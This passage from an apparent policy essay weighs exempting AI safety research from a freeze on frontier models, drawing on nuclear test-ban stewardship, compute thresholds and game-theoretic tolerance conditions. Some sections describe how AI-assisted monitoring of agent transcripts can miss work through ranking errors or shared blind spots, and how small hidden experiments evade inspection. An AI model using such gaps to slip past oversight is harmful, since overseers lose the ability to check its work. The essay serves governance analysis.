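This matters because better methods have contributed much to AI progress. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan still describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both claims can be true because researchers need chips to find out which methods work.

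Peter Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used, and estimates how much compute each took to develop. Roughly half would still have been possible if nobody could use more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or more than eight H100 chips at once.

A large company could easily overlook eight chips. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, the share of compute for research outside capabilities would rise to 11 percent, or 11,000 of 100,000 chips. If each chip is at least as good as an H100, a team that secretly used 11 of those 11,000 chips would exceed Barnett's stricter limit. But it would be using only a thousandth of the compute from which the company draws its random descriptions, so the project would have about a 3 percent chance of appearing in a given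 report. The chance that it appeared at least once in a year of fortnightly reports would be only a little over half.

Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little compute as negligible. This result counts against that assumption, though it may well be sound for the purpose of pacing. Barnett's limits would have prevented about half of the innovations, and he found that compute requirements for the more demanding ones were doubling each year. A method that works in a small model may also fail in a large one, so developers usually need bigger experiments before they rely on it. A rule that covers most of the compute could therefore slow AI considerably even if it misses many small projects.

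A rival under AI deterrence has more to fear from the exceptions, because a protected team might find one method that puts the developer far ahead, and a record of the team's compute use cannot rule that out. Barnett's list also covers innovations that people found mostly without AI agents. Agents that can run thousands of short experiments, like those in Chen and colleagues' study, may get more out of a few chips than earlier researchers did.

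Lifland points out that if rules delay large training runs but allow research into better methods to continue, unused discoveries build up and the next permitted run produces a sudden jump in capability. Other developers might also steal the methods or find them independently. This is a strong reason to count experiments as well as large training runs. It also means that progress could build up unnoticed under a safety exemption while the most capable existing models stayed the same.

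### AI-assisted inspection and secrecy

No team of human auditors could read the records of every job at a large AI company, so AI would have to do much of the inspection. Anthropic already uses Claude in a similar way to measure how much of its research AI performs. According to IT之家, the company compiled about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents. Claude investigated how each type of task was done, and a separate Claude model judged how far AI had automated it. Using one model to investigate and another to judge could also work for sorting safety jobs from capabilities jobs.

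People could still review only a small part of the work. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week for closer inspection, and passes about 50 of the highest priority to people. If inspectors relied on a similar ranking, an error in how the AI set priorities could keep a project from reaching any human reviewer. An inspecting AI may also share blind spots with the AI whose work it inspects, especially if one company trained both. Anthropic plans to admit outside evaluators from several organisations, who would provide some independent check.

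These evaluators would have to keep what they learned secret. METR agreed to this for its assessment of Anthropic, but kept the right to reveal that the company had redacted evidence and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could see where they were relying on its judgement. A rival government would have less reason to accept an evaluator's judgement, particularly if the evaluator came from the developer's country.

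Hostile states do not yet have the tools to verify each other's AI work. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better verification, the data centres could run again for permitted work. Until then, a rival that insists on proof may accept only a shutdown, which would also stop most safety research.

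An AI inspector might eventually make it easier to keep the research secret. Both governments could examine the inspector, run it on the company's records inside a sealed computer, and erase it afterwards. If it reported only "safety" or "capabilities" for each of 1,000 jobs, its answers could carry at most 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 characters of plain text, which is too little to leak a training method in any detail. But the two governments would still have to agree on what to do about the 67 flagged jobs, and someone would have to look at the research itself to find out which 18 of them were mislabelled.

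## Nuclear stockpile stewardship as a model for permitted research

An agreement can avoid sorting research by purpose if it bans one kind of event instead of restricting research. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, for example, forbids nuclear explosions but not research on nuclear weapons. The United States has kept its warheads in service since 1992 without detonating one. Stockpile stewardship, the work of keeping them safe and reliable without test explosions, is now a very large research programme.

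A similar agreement on AI might ban the training of new frontier models but let researchers study existing ones. Inspectors would then look for large training runs and not have to decide which projects were really about safety.

### What the test ban forbids

Under Article I of the treaty, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), each state promises not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The treaty does not define an explosion, but the main nuclear powers have said they understand the ban as a zero-yield standard. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) quotes the State Department's definition of that standard, which rules out any test that produces "a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction of any kind".

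In a chain reaction, each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. If each split causes 0.9 further splits on average, 1,000 initial splits lead to about 10,000 in total and the reaction dies out. If each causes 1.1, the same 1,000 grow to almost 14 million in the 100th generation, which a weapon reaches in about a millionth of a second. An experiment is subcritical if this average stays below one. The treaty allows subcritical experiments, even if they use the same plutonium and high explosives as a bomb.

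The treaty is still not in force. According to the treaty's organisation, CTBTO (2026), 188 states have signed it and 179 have ratified it, but it cannot enter into force until all 44 states on a list of those with nuclear technology ratify it. Nine of these have not done so: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

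The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026) points out that states that have signed the treaty are legally bound not to test, even though it has not entered into force. They have mostly complied. The CTBTO counts tests on ten occasions since 1996, after more than 2,000 tests in the previous five decades, and only North Korea has openly tested this century. Until the treaty enters into force, the main thing missing is the right to demand an on-site inspection.

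Disagreement over inspections had also limited an earlier test ban. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article comparing nuclear and AI verification, gives the example of a 1963 negotiation in which the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. At the time, seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests.

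### How the United States maintains its warheads

President Clinton ordered the stewardship programme in 1993. It employs about 8,100 scientists and 13,200 engineers, according to *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?* (Prager and Córdova Carrizales, 2026). The programme's work has five main parts.

Surveillance comes first, because warheads age. Engineers take a sample of them apart each year and look for corrosion, cracks and chemical changes. Radioactive decay also slowly damages the plutonium. In 2006 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that runs the programme, announced that the plutonium cores of most American warheads should last at least 85 years.

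Computer simulations then estimate how an aged or replaced part would affect an explosion. Scientists can check these simulations against records from the 1,054 nuclear tests the United States carried out between 1945 and 1992.

Subcritical experiments provide new data about plutonium. At an underground laboratory in Nevada, scientists use chemical explosives to compress small amounts of plutonium without starting a self-sustaining reaction. The United States had conducted 34 of these experiments by May 2024, and NNSA wants to conduct three a year by the end of the decade.

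The National Ignition Facility in California reproduces a different part of the explosion, the fusion of hydrogen. Its lasers heat and compress a tiny capsule of fuel to conditions like those in a warhead. In December 2022 a shot released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, the first time a laboratory got more energy from the fuel than the lasers delivered. In 2025 researchers used neutrons from the facility to test how plutonium would withstand an enemy's missile defences.

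The last part is a yearly judgement, in which the directors of three national laboratories and the commander of US nuclear forces report to the President and Congress on whether the weapons are still safe and reliable. According to Prager and Córdova Carrizales, a typical technical standard is 90 percent confidence that a warhead's yield will be within 10 percent of the specified figure, which is between 90 and 110 kilotons for a 100-kiloton warhead.

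These assessments have never led to a test. In *The CTBT at 30*, Kimball (2026), the director of the Arms Control Association, says the laboratories have confirmed year after year that they have no technical reason to test. The laboratories are judging their own work, but they also have some reason to exaggerate problems, since problems bring them funding.

The programme's task is fairly tractable. Prager and Córdova Carrizales cite a National Academy of Sciences finding that the nuclear parts of American weapons had always produced the specified yield, so reliability depended entirely on the non-nuclear parts, which engineers can test without a nuclear explosion. George Miller, a former director of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, adds that nuclear tests alone never certified a weapon, because there were too few to cover the full range of conditions.

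Stockpile stewardship is still expensive. NNSA requested $4.2 billion for research, technology and engineering in fiscal year 2026, compared with about $2 billion in 2019. According to the Department of Energy (2025), this funding is part of a larger account that also covers refurbishing and acquiring weapons. NNSA requested $27.4 billion for that account for 2027. GAO, the US government's auditor, reports that many of the science facilities are decades old.

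### Whether the programme also improves weapons

Prager and Córdova Carrizales, two physicists, argue that the stewardship programme breaks the spirit of the test ban. The treaty's preamble describes its purpose as limiting the improvement of nuclear weapons, which a test ban does by limiting what scientists can learn. But they think the United States now learns more about nuclear explosions from stewardship than it did from testing.

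Official aims have also changed. The programme's 1994 strategy stated that nobody was designing new weapons, though its aims included breakthroughs that could support new designs later. By 2018 American policy had rejected a permanent rule against new nuclear capabilities, and the 2025 plan includes choosing warheads for "anticipated future threats". In April 2026 the head of NNSA told Congress that the agency would no longer be "solely" a scientific stewardship organisation and would focus on weapons production (Williams 2026). He cited the B61-13, a new version of a 1960s bomb, which was almost a year ahead of schedule.

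JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, warned in 1994 that other countries might see stewardship as an attempt to keep developing more sophisticated weapons. India objected more broadly to a treaty that let others keep their arsenals. Its ambassador said in June 1996 that India could not accept limits on its capability while other countries refused to commit to disarmament. India, Bhutan and Libya cast the only votes against the treaty at the United Nations that September, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026). India tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

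The other established nuclear powers responded by building their own programmes. In 2014, France opened a laser comparable to the American National Ignition Facility. Satellite images show China building a fusion laboratory whose experimental bay is about 50 percent larger than the American facility's. Prager and Córdova Carrizales see this as a possible sign of an arms race, though the Chinese laboratory could also support fusion power research.

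Stewardship has almost certainly made American scientists better at weapons physics, but it is less clear that this knowledge has produced much better weapons. Before the ban, the United States tested mainly to develop new designs. A designer who departs far from a tested warhead now has only calculations to rely on. The Congressional Research Service notes that some analysts expect new designs to lead to demands for explosive tests. If they are right, the ban still limits what designers can do with their knowledge.

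The ban also favours the country that has already tested most. The United States has carried out over 1,000 tests, Russia 715 and China 45. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that Russia and China would gain more than the United States from a return to testing because they have less data and weaker computational tools. American officials have used this advantage as an argument for the ban, but it also gives China a reason to resent the ban.

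### Accusations of secret tests

Since 2019, the US government has accused Russia of nuclear experiments that exceeded zero yield. It had also expressed concern about Chinese activities, but did not directly accuse China of a nuclear explosion until February 2026. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports the US charge that China conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing for tests with yields equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT.

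China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own tests. Russia says it is keeping to its moratorium. TASS's *US Department of State claims that Russia, China conducted nuclear tests* quotes an American official acknowledging that both countries deny testing.

The public evidence is inconclusive. Robert Floyd, head of the CTBTO, said its sensors had detected two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart on that day (CTBTO, 2026). The network can identify events consistent with nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, and these were far smaller, so the data could not establish a cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a signal consistent with either an explosion or an earthquake, and could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

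The United States says that China hid its tests by decoupling, which means exploding a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. A 2012 National Academies report found that decoupling in rock would reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. A 300-ton explosion would look like one of 8 to 15 tons. The report also warned that a tester could not be sure in advance how well the cavity would work.

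A country that successfully hid a nuclear test might not gain much from it. The same report judged that explosions under 100 tons could help with safety tests and simple low-yield devices, but that a country would need 100 to 1,000 tons to pursue improved implosion designs. An earlier Academy review, which Kimball cites, found that tests below 10 tons had little or no value for new designs, especially for countries with much testing experience. The tests that are hardest to detect are therefore the least useful, although some useful tests could still fall below the global network's 500-tonne detection limit.

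Governments are looking for better ways to check for nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment to learn what a muffled test looks like. In October 2026, the United States and China were discussing reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, according to *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026). Kimball suggests placing neutron detectors at each country's subcritical experiments, which could confirm that no self-sustaining reaction had taken place.

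### The pressure to resume testing

President Trump said in October 2025 that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. According to The Washington Times (2026), the State Department's Christopher Yeaw defended this by quoting a nuclear scientist who said that a country that kept to zero yield while its rivals tested would be at an "intolerable disadvantage". Other supporters think the United States should test new weapons to stay ahead of Russia and China combined.

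Opponents reply that American tests would free every other country to test. The experts in Losey's *Experts* (2025) expected other countries to use the opportunity to catch up. President Putin said Russia would respond in kind to any test, and the UN's disarmament chief has also warned of reciprocal tests, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

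It is unclear what the President meant by testing. An internal NNSA document from February 2026 describes a plan to carry out his directive before the end of 2028, but Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) found no line for nuclear tests in the 2027 budget. Kimball considers the threat real but thinks opposition at home and abroad limits what the administration can do.

The dispute is discouraging for AI deterrence. Two tiny seismic events that independent experts could not identify became part of the case for ending more than 30 years of restraint in nuclear testing. A government that saw equally ambiguous signs of a forbidden training run might have only weeks to act, and under AI deterrence it could respond with sabotage.

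### What would correspond to a test in AI

Comparisons between nuclear weapons and AI are common. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and sorted them into four areas: the early history of the technology, international security, international agreements and domestic safety rules. Some writers focus on the nuclear test ban. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) says the sensors used to monitor the ban offer lessons for AI treaties, and in Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties*, Tim Fist credits seismic monitoring with making the ban possible. Both comparisons concern how to detect violations. Stockpile stewardship raises the further question of what research can achieve while a ban holds. The analogy with AI still needs to be tested, and no settled proposal rests on it.

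| In nuclear stewardship | Closest counterpart in AI | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Test explosion | Training a new frontier model | The explosion destroys the device, but training leaves a working model |
| Frozen stockpile | Existing frontier models | Anyone who has a model's weights can copy it and put it to work |
| Surveillance of ageing warheads | Repeated tests and interpretability work on existing models | A model does not decay, though people find new ways to use and attack it |
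| Computer simulation | Experiments on small models to predict how larger ones behave | Nobody has records of how much stronger models behaved |
| Subcritical experiments | Further training below a size limit | Physics does not supply the limit |
| Laser fusion | Small models trained to show a failure expected in stronger ones | The imitation may differ from the real failure in unknown ways |
| Yearly certification | A yearly safety report by developers and outside evaluators | Very little |

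The closest AI equivalent to stockpile stewardship is safety research on existing models while nobody trains a new one. In one respect, AI researchers would be better off than weapons scientists, because they could run a frozen model as often as they liked, while weapons scientists can never detonate the warheads they study. If stewardship has answered most questions about old warheads under much harsher restrictions, safety researchers should have many years of productive work with a frozen set of models.

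The frozen models would also deserve more study than old warheads do, because people use AI models every day and an undiscovered flaw in one can do harm. Prager and Córdova Carrizales would accept a smaller stewardship programme because no enemy is likely to doubt that thousands of American warheads work, but that argument does not apply to AI models.

Stewardship gives much less support to the hope that research on frozen models could make the next model safe. Weapons scientists mostly have to show that a design with a good test record still works, while alignment researchers want to know whether a stronger, unbuilt model will behave well. The nuclear equivalent would be certifying an entirely new kind of warhead from calculations alone, and analysts expect that situation to produce demands for a test.

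From a rival's point of view, alignment research also resembles stewardship because some of its benefits are shared and others go mainly to the country doing it. Making a warhead less likely to explode by accident is good for everybody, but making it more reliable mainly helps its owner. Stewardship shows that rivals can tolerate this mixture for decades, at least when they can run the same kind of programme themselves.

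### The missing threshold

The test ban needs no rule about the purpose of research because a subcritical experiment is physically different from a nuclear explosion. An AI treaty would instead have to set a numerical threshold. For example, Article IV of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and further training above 10^23, and would not require runs below 10^22 to be reported.

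InstructGPT, the best-known case of capability spillover from safety research, would have fallen below such a line, making it the AI equivalent of a subcritical experiment. Its main reinforcement learning run used about 5 × 10^21 operations, which is roughly a twentieth of the draft's limit on further training and about half the level at which a developer would have to report a run.

A lower limit would catch such runs but also hold back safety research. There may be no size limit that separates permitted from prohibited training runs the way criticality separates permitted from prohibited experiments under the test ban, because a run's usefulness also depends on its method and data.

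### What a monitor would miss

A nuclear explosion shakes the ground and may release radioactive gas, so outsiders can often detect it without entering the country. A large training run is also a physical event, and Daley considers such runs reasonable to monitor for now. But *Why I think a global AI pause almost certainly won't happen* (2026) argues that algorithmic improvements leave no physical traces and that a frontier training run may look like ordinary cloud computing.

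The most reassuring feature of the test ban is that countries with long testing experience gain little from the smallest nuclear tests, which are the hardest to detect. In AI, however, the experiments that are hardest to detect may be among the most valuable, as Barnett's list of training innovations suggests.

The frozen models may also become more capable, unlike warheads, which do not become more powerful when their owners find better ways to use them. Daley notes that a model can gain new capabilities when developers let it reason for longer, without any new training run. Better software for directing a group of agents could have a similar effect.

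*AI Breakout Time* points out that existing models can also help build their successors. Under a freeze, a developer could have its models search for better training methods year after year and call the work stewardship. The rule that only models at least nine months old may do AI research would soon stop helping, because every existing model would be old enough. A freeze would therefore need a separate limit on the compute used for such research.

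### How quickly a freeze could end

Stewardship has always included preparation in case the ban fails. Clinton's 1993 orders protected the country's ability to resume testing, and subcritical experiments help keep the necessary staff in practice. The Department of Energy and the laboratory directors estimate that a simple test to send a political signal might take six to ten months to prepare, a test with full instruments 24 to 36 months, and a test to develop a new kind of weapon up to 60 months. Rivals would probably notice at least some of the preparations.

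AI findings can improve the next system much sooner. In the earlier illustration, a programme with 100,000 chips could train a new frontier model in 90 days. A team that had spent two years under a freeze could apply everything it had learned to that run, including any methods it had found while studying safety. The resulting model could be far ahead of the old ones, and it would be usable as soon as it was finished, whereas a country that has tested a new warhead still has to manufacture it.

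A long freeze would therefore help safety research but become more dangerous to break over time. A compute limit on research would slow the build-up of unused methods, and publishing safety findings would let both sides benefit from them. Neither measure would give a rival the months or years of warning that come with preparing a new nuclear weapon. To provide that warning, an agreement would have to limit the number of chips that a developer could quickly switch from studying old models to training a new one.

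## When a rival would accept the exemption

A cap on chips gives a rival time to react if a safety programme turns into something else. The rival may still prefer to attack early, while the programme is weak. The choice depends on what the rival would lose by attacking and what it risks by waiting.

### A condition for tolerance

A simple inequality shows how these considerations trade off. It is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the quantities in it. A government leaves a rival's safety project alone if

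rL + C > pD + S.

The left side is what the government loses by attacking:

- r is the amount by which the project lowers the chance of a disaster that harms both countries, and L is what that disaster would cost the government;
- C is the cost of sabotage, including the risk that it leads to war.

The right side is what the government risks by leaving the project alone:

- p is the chance that the project is cover for a bid for dominance, and D is the loss if the other side becomes dominant;
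- S is the harm from capability spillover, which the government suffers even if the project is honest.

Suppose the government would lose 100 units in a shared disaster, 80 if the other side became dominant, 3 by sabotaging the project and 2 from spillover if it let the project continue. The project lowers the chance of disaster by five percentage points. Tolerating it then saves the government 0.05 × 100 + 3 = 8 units, against an expected loss of 80p + 2, where p is the probability that the project is dishonest. The two are equal when p is 0.075, so the government tolerates the project only if it is at least 92.5 percent sure that the project is honest.

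That is a demanding standard for a project that would greatly benefit the government. If the government saw no safety benefit, it would tolerate the project only if the chance that it was a cover were 1.25 percent or less. If the harm to the government from spillover were 8 or more, it would not tolerate even a project it knew to be genuine.

The inequality counts the project's full safety benefit even when the project is a cover. Correcting this lowers the limit slightly, to about 7.1 percent. The inequality also treats sabotage as always successful. If an attack fails half the time, the government faces all the drawbacks of an attack for half the effect, and the limit rises to about 11 percent.

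Making sabotage more difficult or risky protects dishonest projects as well as honest ones. A developer could make sabotage more difficult by hardening its data centres, but if it also refused transparency, Hendrycks and Khoja would take the combination as confirmation of hostile intentions, so p would rise too. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask how states could aim their strikes narrowly to avoid escalation. Narrow strikes would make a war less likely, but they would also make a rival more tempted to attack a safety project on weak evidence.

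### What inspection, publication and sharing change

Several measures could make a rival more tolerant by changing different parts of the inequality. The table changes one number at a time and keeps the others as they were.

| Measure | Assumed effect | Highest chance of cover the rival tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.5% |
| The developer publishes its results | The rival gets the same capability gains, so S falls from 2 to 0 | 10% |
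| The developer helps the rival use its safety methods | The rival's own models become safer too, so r rises from 0.05 to 0.10 | 13.75% |
| The developer shares access to its strongest systems | Dominance is harder to achieve, so D falls from 80 to 40 | 15% |
| Inspectors check the project | The rival revises its estimate of p | 7.5% |

The three forms of openness together would raise the limit to 32.5 percent. The developer also gives up much of its lead, and publication helps countries that have promised nothing in return.

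Inspection changes what the rival believes about a particular project but doesn't change the limit. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 projects with the error rates used earlier, catching 90 percent of mislabelled projects and wrongly flagging 5 percent of honest ones. A rival that thinks a fifth of the projects are cover would tolerate none of them unchecked. But the inspectors would clear 780 projects, each with about a 2.6 percent chance of being cover, which is low enough for the rival to tolerate them.

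The same check can make a trusting rival more dangerous. Without inspection, a rival that thinks only 2 percent of projects are cover would leave them all alone. If the check flags 67 projects, as in the earlier example, the rival has reason to attack all of them, even though 49 are honest. A second, independent check would clear about 48 of the 67, and each cleared project would have less than a 4 percent chance of being cover. An agreement that provides for inspection should therefore require a second check before anyone acts on the first.

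### How successful safety research can alarm a rival

In the inequality so far, any reduction in the risk of disaster counts as a gain for the rival. But if an American company learns to control a superintelligence, China avoids a disaster and may face American dominance instead.

In the worst case, dominance follows every time the research prevents a disaster. The rival then gains only the difference between the two outcomes, 100 − 80 = 20. The safety benefit falls from 5 units to 1, and the rival tolerates only a 2.5 percent chance of cover. If it considers dominance as bad as the disaster, as Delaney suggests China would, the research is worth nothing to it, the limit falls to 1 percent, and only the cost of sabotage protects the project.

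Safety research can also make its owner readier to race. Suppose a government would gain 80 units by becoming dominant and lose 100 in a disaster, and q is the chance that racing ends in disaster. Racing alone is worthwhile if

80(1 − q) > 100q,

which holds when q is below about 44 percent. At 50 percent, the government holds back. If safety research lowers q to 40 percent, it races, and everybody now faces a 40 percent chance of a disaster that nobody was risking before.

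Making a technology safer can lead people to take more risks with it, which economists call risk compensation. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states deciding whether to deploy a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. When the states are not yet deploying the riskiest versions, making those versions safer reduces the shared risk by less than expected or even increases it. This result is awkward for AI deterrence, which aims to make states hold back, because states that are holding back have more room to speed up in response to safer technology than states already racing as fast as they can.

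A newer model suggests that the kind of safety research matters. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each choose how fast to advance, from a full stop to top speed. The safe level of capability rises at a steady rate, and once the more advanced firm exceeds it, both firms face a risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The firms can only end up racing if this risk is low, only pacing is stable if it is high, and either can happen in between. The economists think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

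One comparison from the model is simple enough to work through. Let k be the rate at which profits grow when both firms race, g the speed at which the safe level rises as a fraction of top speed, and h the yearly rate of disaster while they race. If h is constant, two firms that are level with each other and exactly at the safe level do better by pacing together than by racing when

h > (1 − g)k.

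If profits grow by 10 percent a year and the safe level rises at half of top speed, pacing is better when the risk exceeds 5 percent a year. If the safe level rises at four-fifths of top speed, the threshold falls to 2 percent a year, because the firms give up less by waiting for the safe level to rise.

Research that lets developers build more capable systems safely, such as a method for aligning the next AI system, favours pacing. Research that only makes reckless development less deadly, which may include better emergency shutdowns, favours racing. Much safety research probably does some of both. In the model, even very fast safety progress does not rule out a race, since each firm may race because it expects the other to.

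Fudenberg and Koh also assume that the safe level keeps rising while the firms pause. In effect, the firms in their model already have a safety exemption. If a pause stopped safety research too, the safe level would stop rising and the firms would have no reason to wait.

### How a developer could answer this fear

The best argument for the exemption is that a rival has reason to fear a much more capable system in someone else's hands, and safety research on existing models does not create one. While a ban on new frontier models holds, better control of existing models gives the developer little extra power, so an exemption limited to them avoids most of this threat. The remaining danger is that success will tempt the developer to end the ban.

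Alignment research may also help the developer reassure its rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if powerful AI let it do so easily. It suggests, among other things, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that specifies how a model should behave. This can only work if developers know how to make a model follow its specification.

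Such promises are hard to trust. A country may keep its word while it needs trading partners and allies, but its present conduct is weak evidence of what it would do once AI had made it far stronger than everyone else. Its leaders and their aims can also change. Patell and Guest think public promises alone would be weak for these reasons, and they also consider measures that would make it difficult or impossible to attack other countries' sovereignty. A specification has a similar weakness because the model's owner could retrain the model. The rival would need to confirm which model was running and that nobody had altered it.

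However, a rival may not need complete reassurance, because it may doubt that AI can deliver lasting dominance, that the United States is about to achieve it, or that the United States would use it to destroy other states. If the rival thinks each of these claims is as likely as not, given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is one in eight. In the worst case above, the danger that honest research leads to dominance counted as a loss of 4 units for the rival. With these doubts, the loss falls to half a unit, and the chance of cover that the rival would tolerate rises from 2.5 percent to nearly 7 percent.

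Patell and Guest rightly criticise Hendrycks and Khoja for asserting that states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence without considering whether a state could earn some trust. The inequality shows that modest reassurance can achieve a lot, because the rival only has to become more confident than it was.

### The leader and the follower

A safety exemption with identical terms for both countries would affect them unequally. The country that is behind has more to fear from a mislabelled project, because the leader is closer to dominance. If the leader could lose at most 40 units to a mislabelled project, it would tolerate a 15 percent chance that the follower's project is mislabelled. The follower could lose 80 units, so it would tolerate only a 7.5 percent chance. The leader also has the most capable models to study, so its researchers would get more out of the exemption.

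*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. The earlier calculation suggests that a government that expects more than a 44 percent chance of disaster should hold back whatever the other side does. A more optimistic government would prefer to race alone, so it has reason to hold back only if it believes the other side would notice and respond. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit, which would help each side notice if the other raced.

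Restraint can be rational for China even if a particular agreement is not. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. It says the United States should be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Such a threat makes refusing worse for China but does not make second place any safer. A Chinese government that signed under pressure would also have more reason to cheat later.

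In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the follower advances at top speed until it catches up, while the leader at some point stops and waits, either for the follower or for the safe level to rise. Amodei, by contrast, hopes to slow down without giving up the American lead. A follower might find it much easier to tolerate the leader's safety research if it expected to catch up while that research went on.

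Whether a closer race is safer depends on how hostile the countries are. An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because both powers would then get transformative AI at about the same time, preserving the balance between them. Stafford and colleagues' model only partly supports this. When the countries are very hostile and the trailing country is close behind, it cuts corners in the hope of winning, and letting it catch up lowers the shared risk. When they are only moderately hostile, the trailing country waits unless it catches up, so closing the gap raises the risk.

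People seem to behave somewhat like the hostile follower. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice. The risk fell on the player who took it, so the game is weaker evidence about disasters that harm everyone. Its players were also not governments.

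The leader could also share some of its technical advances in return for the follower giving up the most dangerous technologies. *IAEA Solution* (2022) models such a bargain. In the model, it works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. This is plausible, because a leader with a tiny lead has little to offer and one with a huge lead has little need of the follower's cooperation. Safety research would be a natural thing to share, but some of it also raises capabilities, so the leader might be giving away part of its lead.

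### Chinese positions on restraint

Chinese officials rejected the American companies' calls for a slowdown in September 2026. According to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hamper sound global governance of AI. SEJ's *China Pushes Back On Calls For An AI Slowdown* (2026) reported similar objections from commentators aligned with the Chinese government. President Trump also refused, writing on the same day as Guo's remarks that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president.

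The most common Chinese suspicion is that talk of safety protects the American lead. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise (Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). American controls on chip exports make this suspicion easy to understand. Chinese analysts may also see little difference between American companies and the American state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power.

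Nuclear history may not reassure Chinese officials either. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts a meeting in which its American writer reminded a counterpart in Beijing how long the Americans and Soviets had taken to coordinate on nuclear weapons after the Cuban missile crisis. "That did not end well for the Soviet Union," the counterpart replied. This is only one remark, but it suggests that Cold War precedents such as the test ban will appeal more to the Americans, who won. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* adds that the Americans and Soviets reached their first agreements only after the crisis had frightened them, and that Chinese leaders have had no comparable experience.

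In the inequality, these statements imply a low r and a high p and S. If a Chinese official thought that an American safety project cut the risk of disaster by one percentage point instead of five, they would tolerate only a 2.5 percent chance that the project was cover. But public statements are also bargaining positions, because a government that admitted that it feared losing control of AI would find it harder to refuse limits on its own programme.

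China has also shown signs of interest in safety. The United States and China agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2026 they said they would resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year halt. Chinese developers have signed voluntary safety commitments at home, and Chinese and Western academics have jointly said that methods for verifying claims about AI could be a subject for joint research. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) considers a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but sees an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

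None of these Chinese statements concerns an exemption for safety research. China could reject a slowdown and still prefer that nobody attack its alignment researchers. Persuading China to extend the same protection to American laboratories would be harder, especially if it believed the protected work would help the United States stay ahead.

### What rivals could research together

A rival would be less suspicious of a joint safety project, because its own scientists would be taking part. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether cooperation in each of four areas could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help one rival more than the other, expose secrets, or create an opportunity for sabotage.

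| Area | Why rivals might share it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification, such as proving how much compute a training run used | Confirming a known fact about a system seldom makes the system more capable | Inspectors could learn about a data centre's security, or a partner could plant a flaw that lets it cheat later |
| Protocols, such as common definitions of an AI incident | They mostly record what both sides already know | Governments could shape the standards to suit their own industries |
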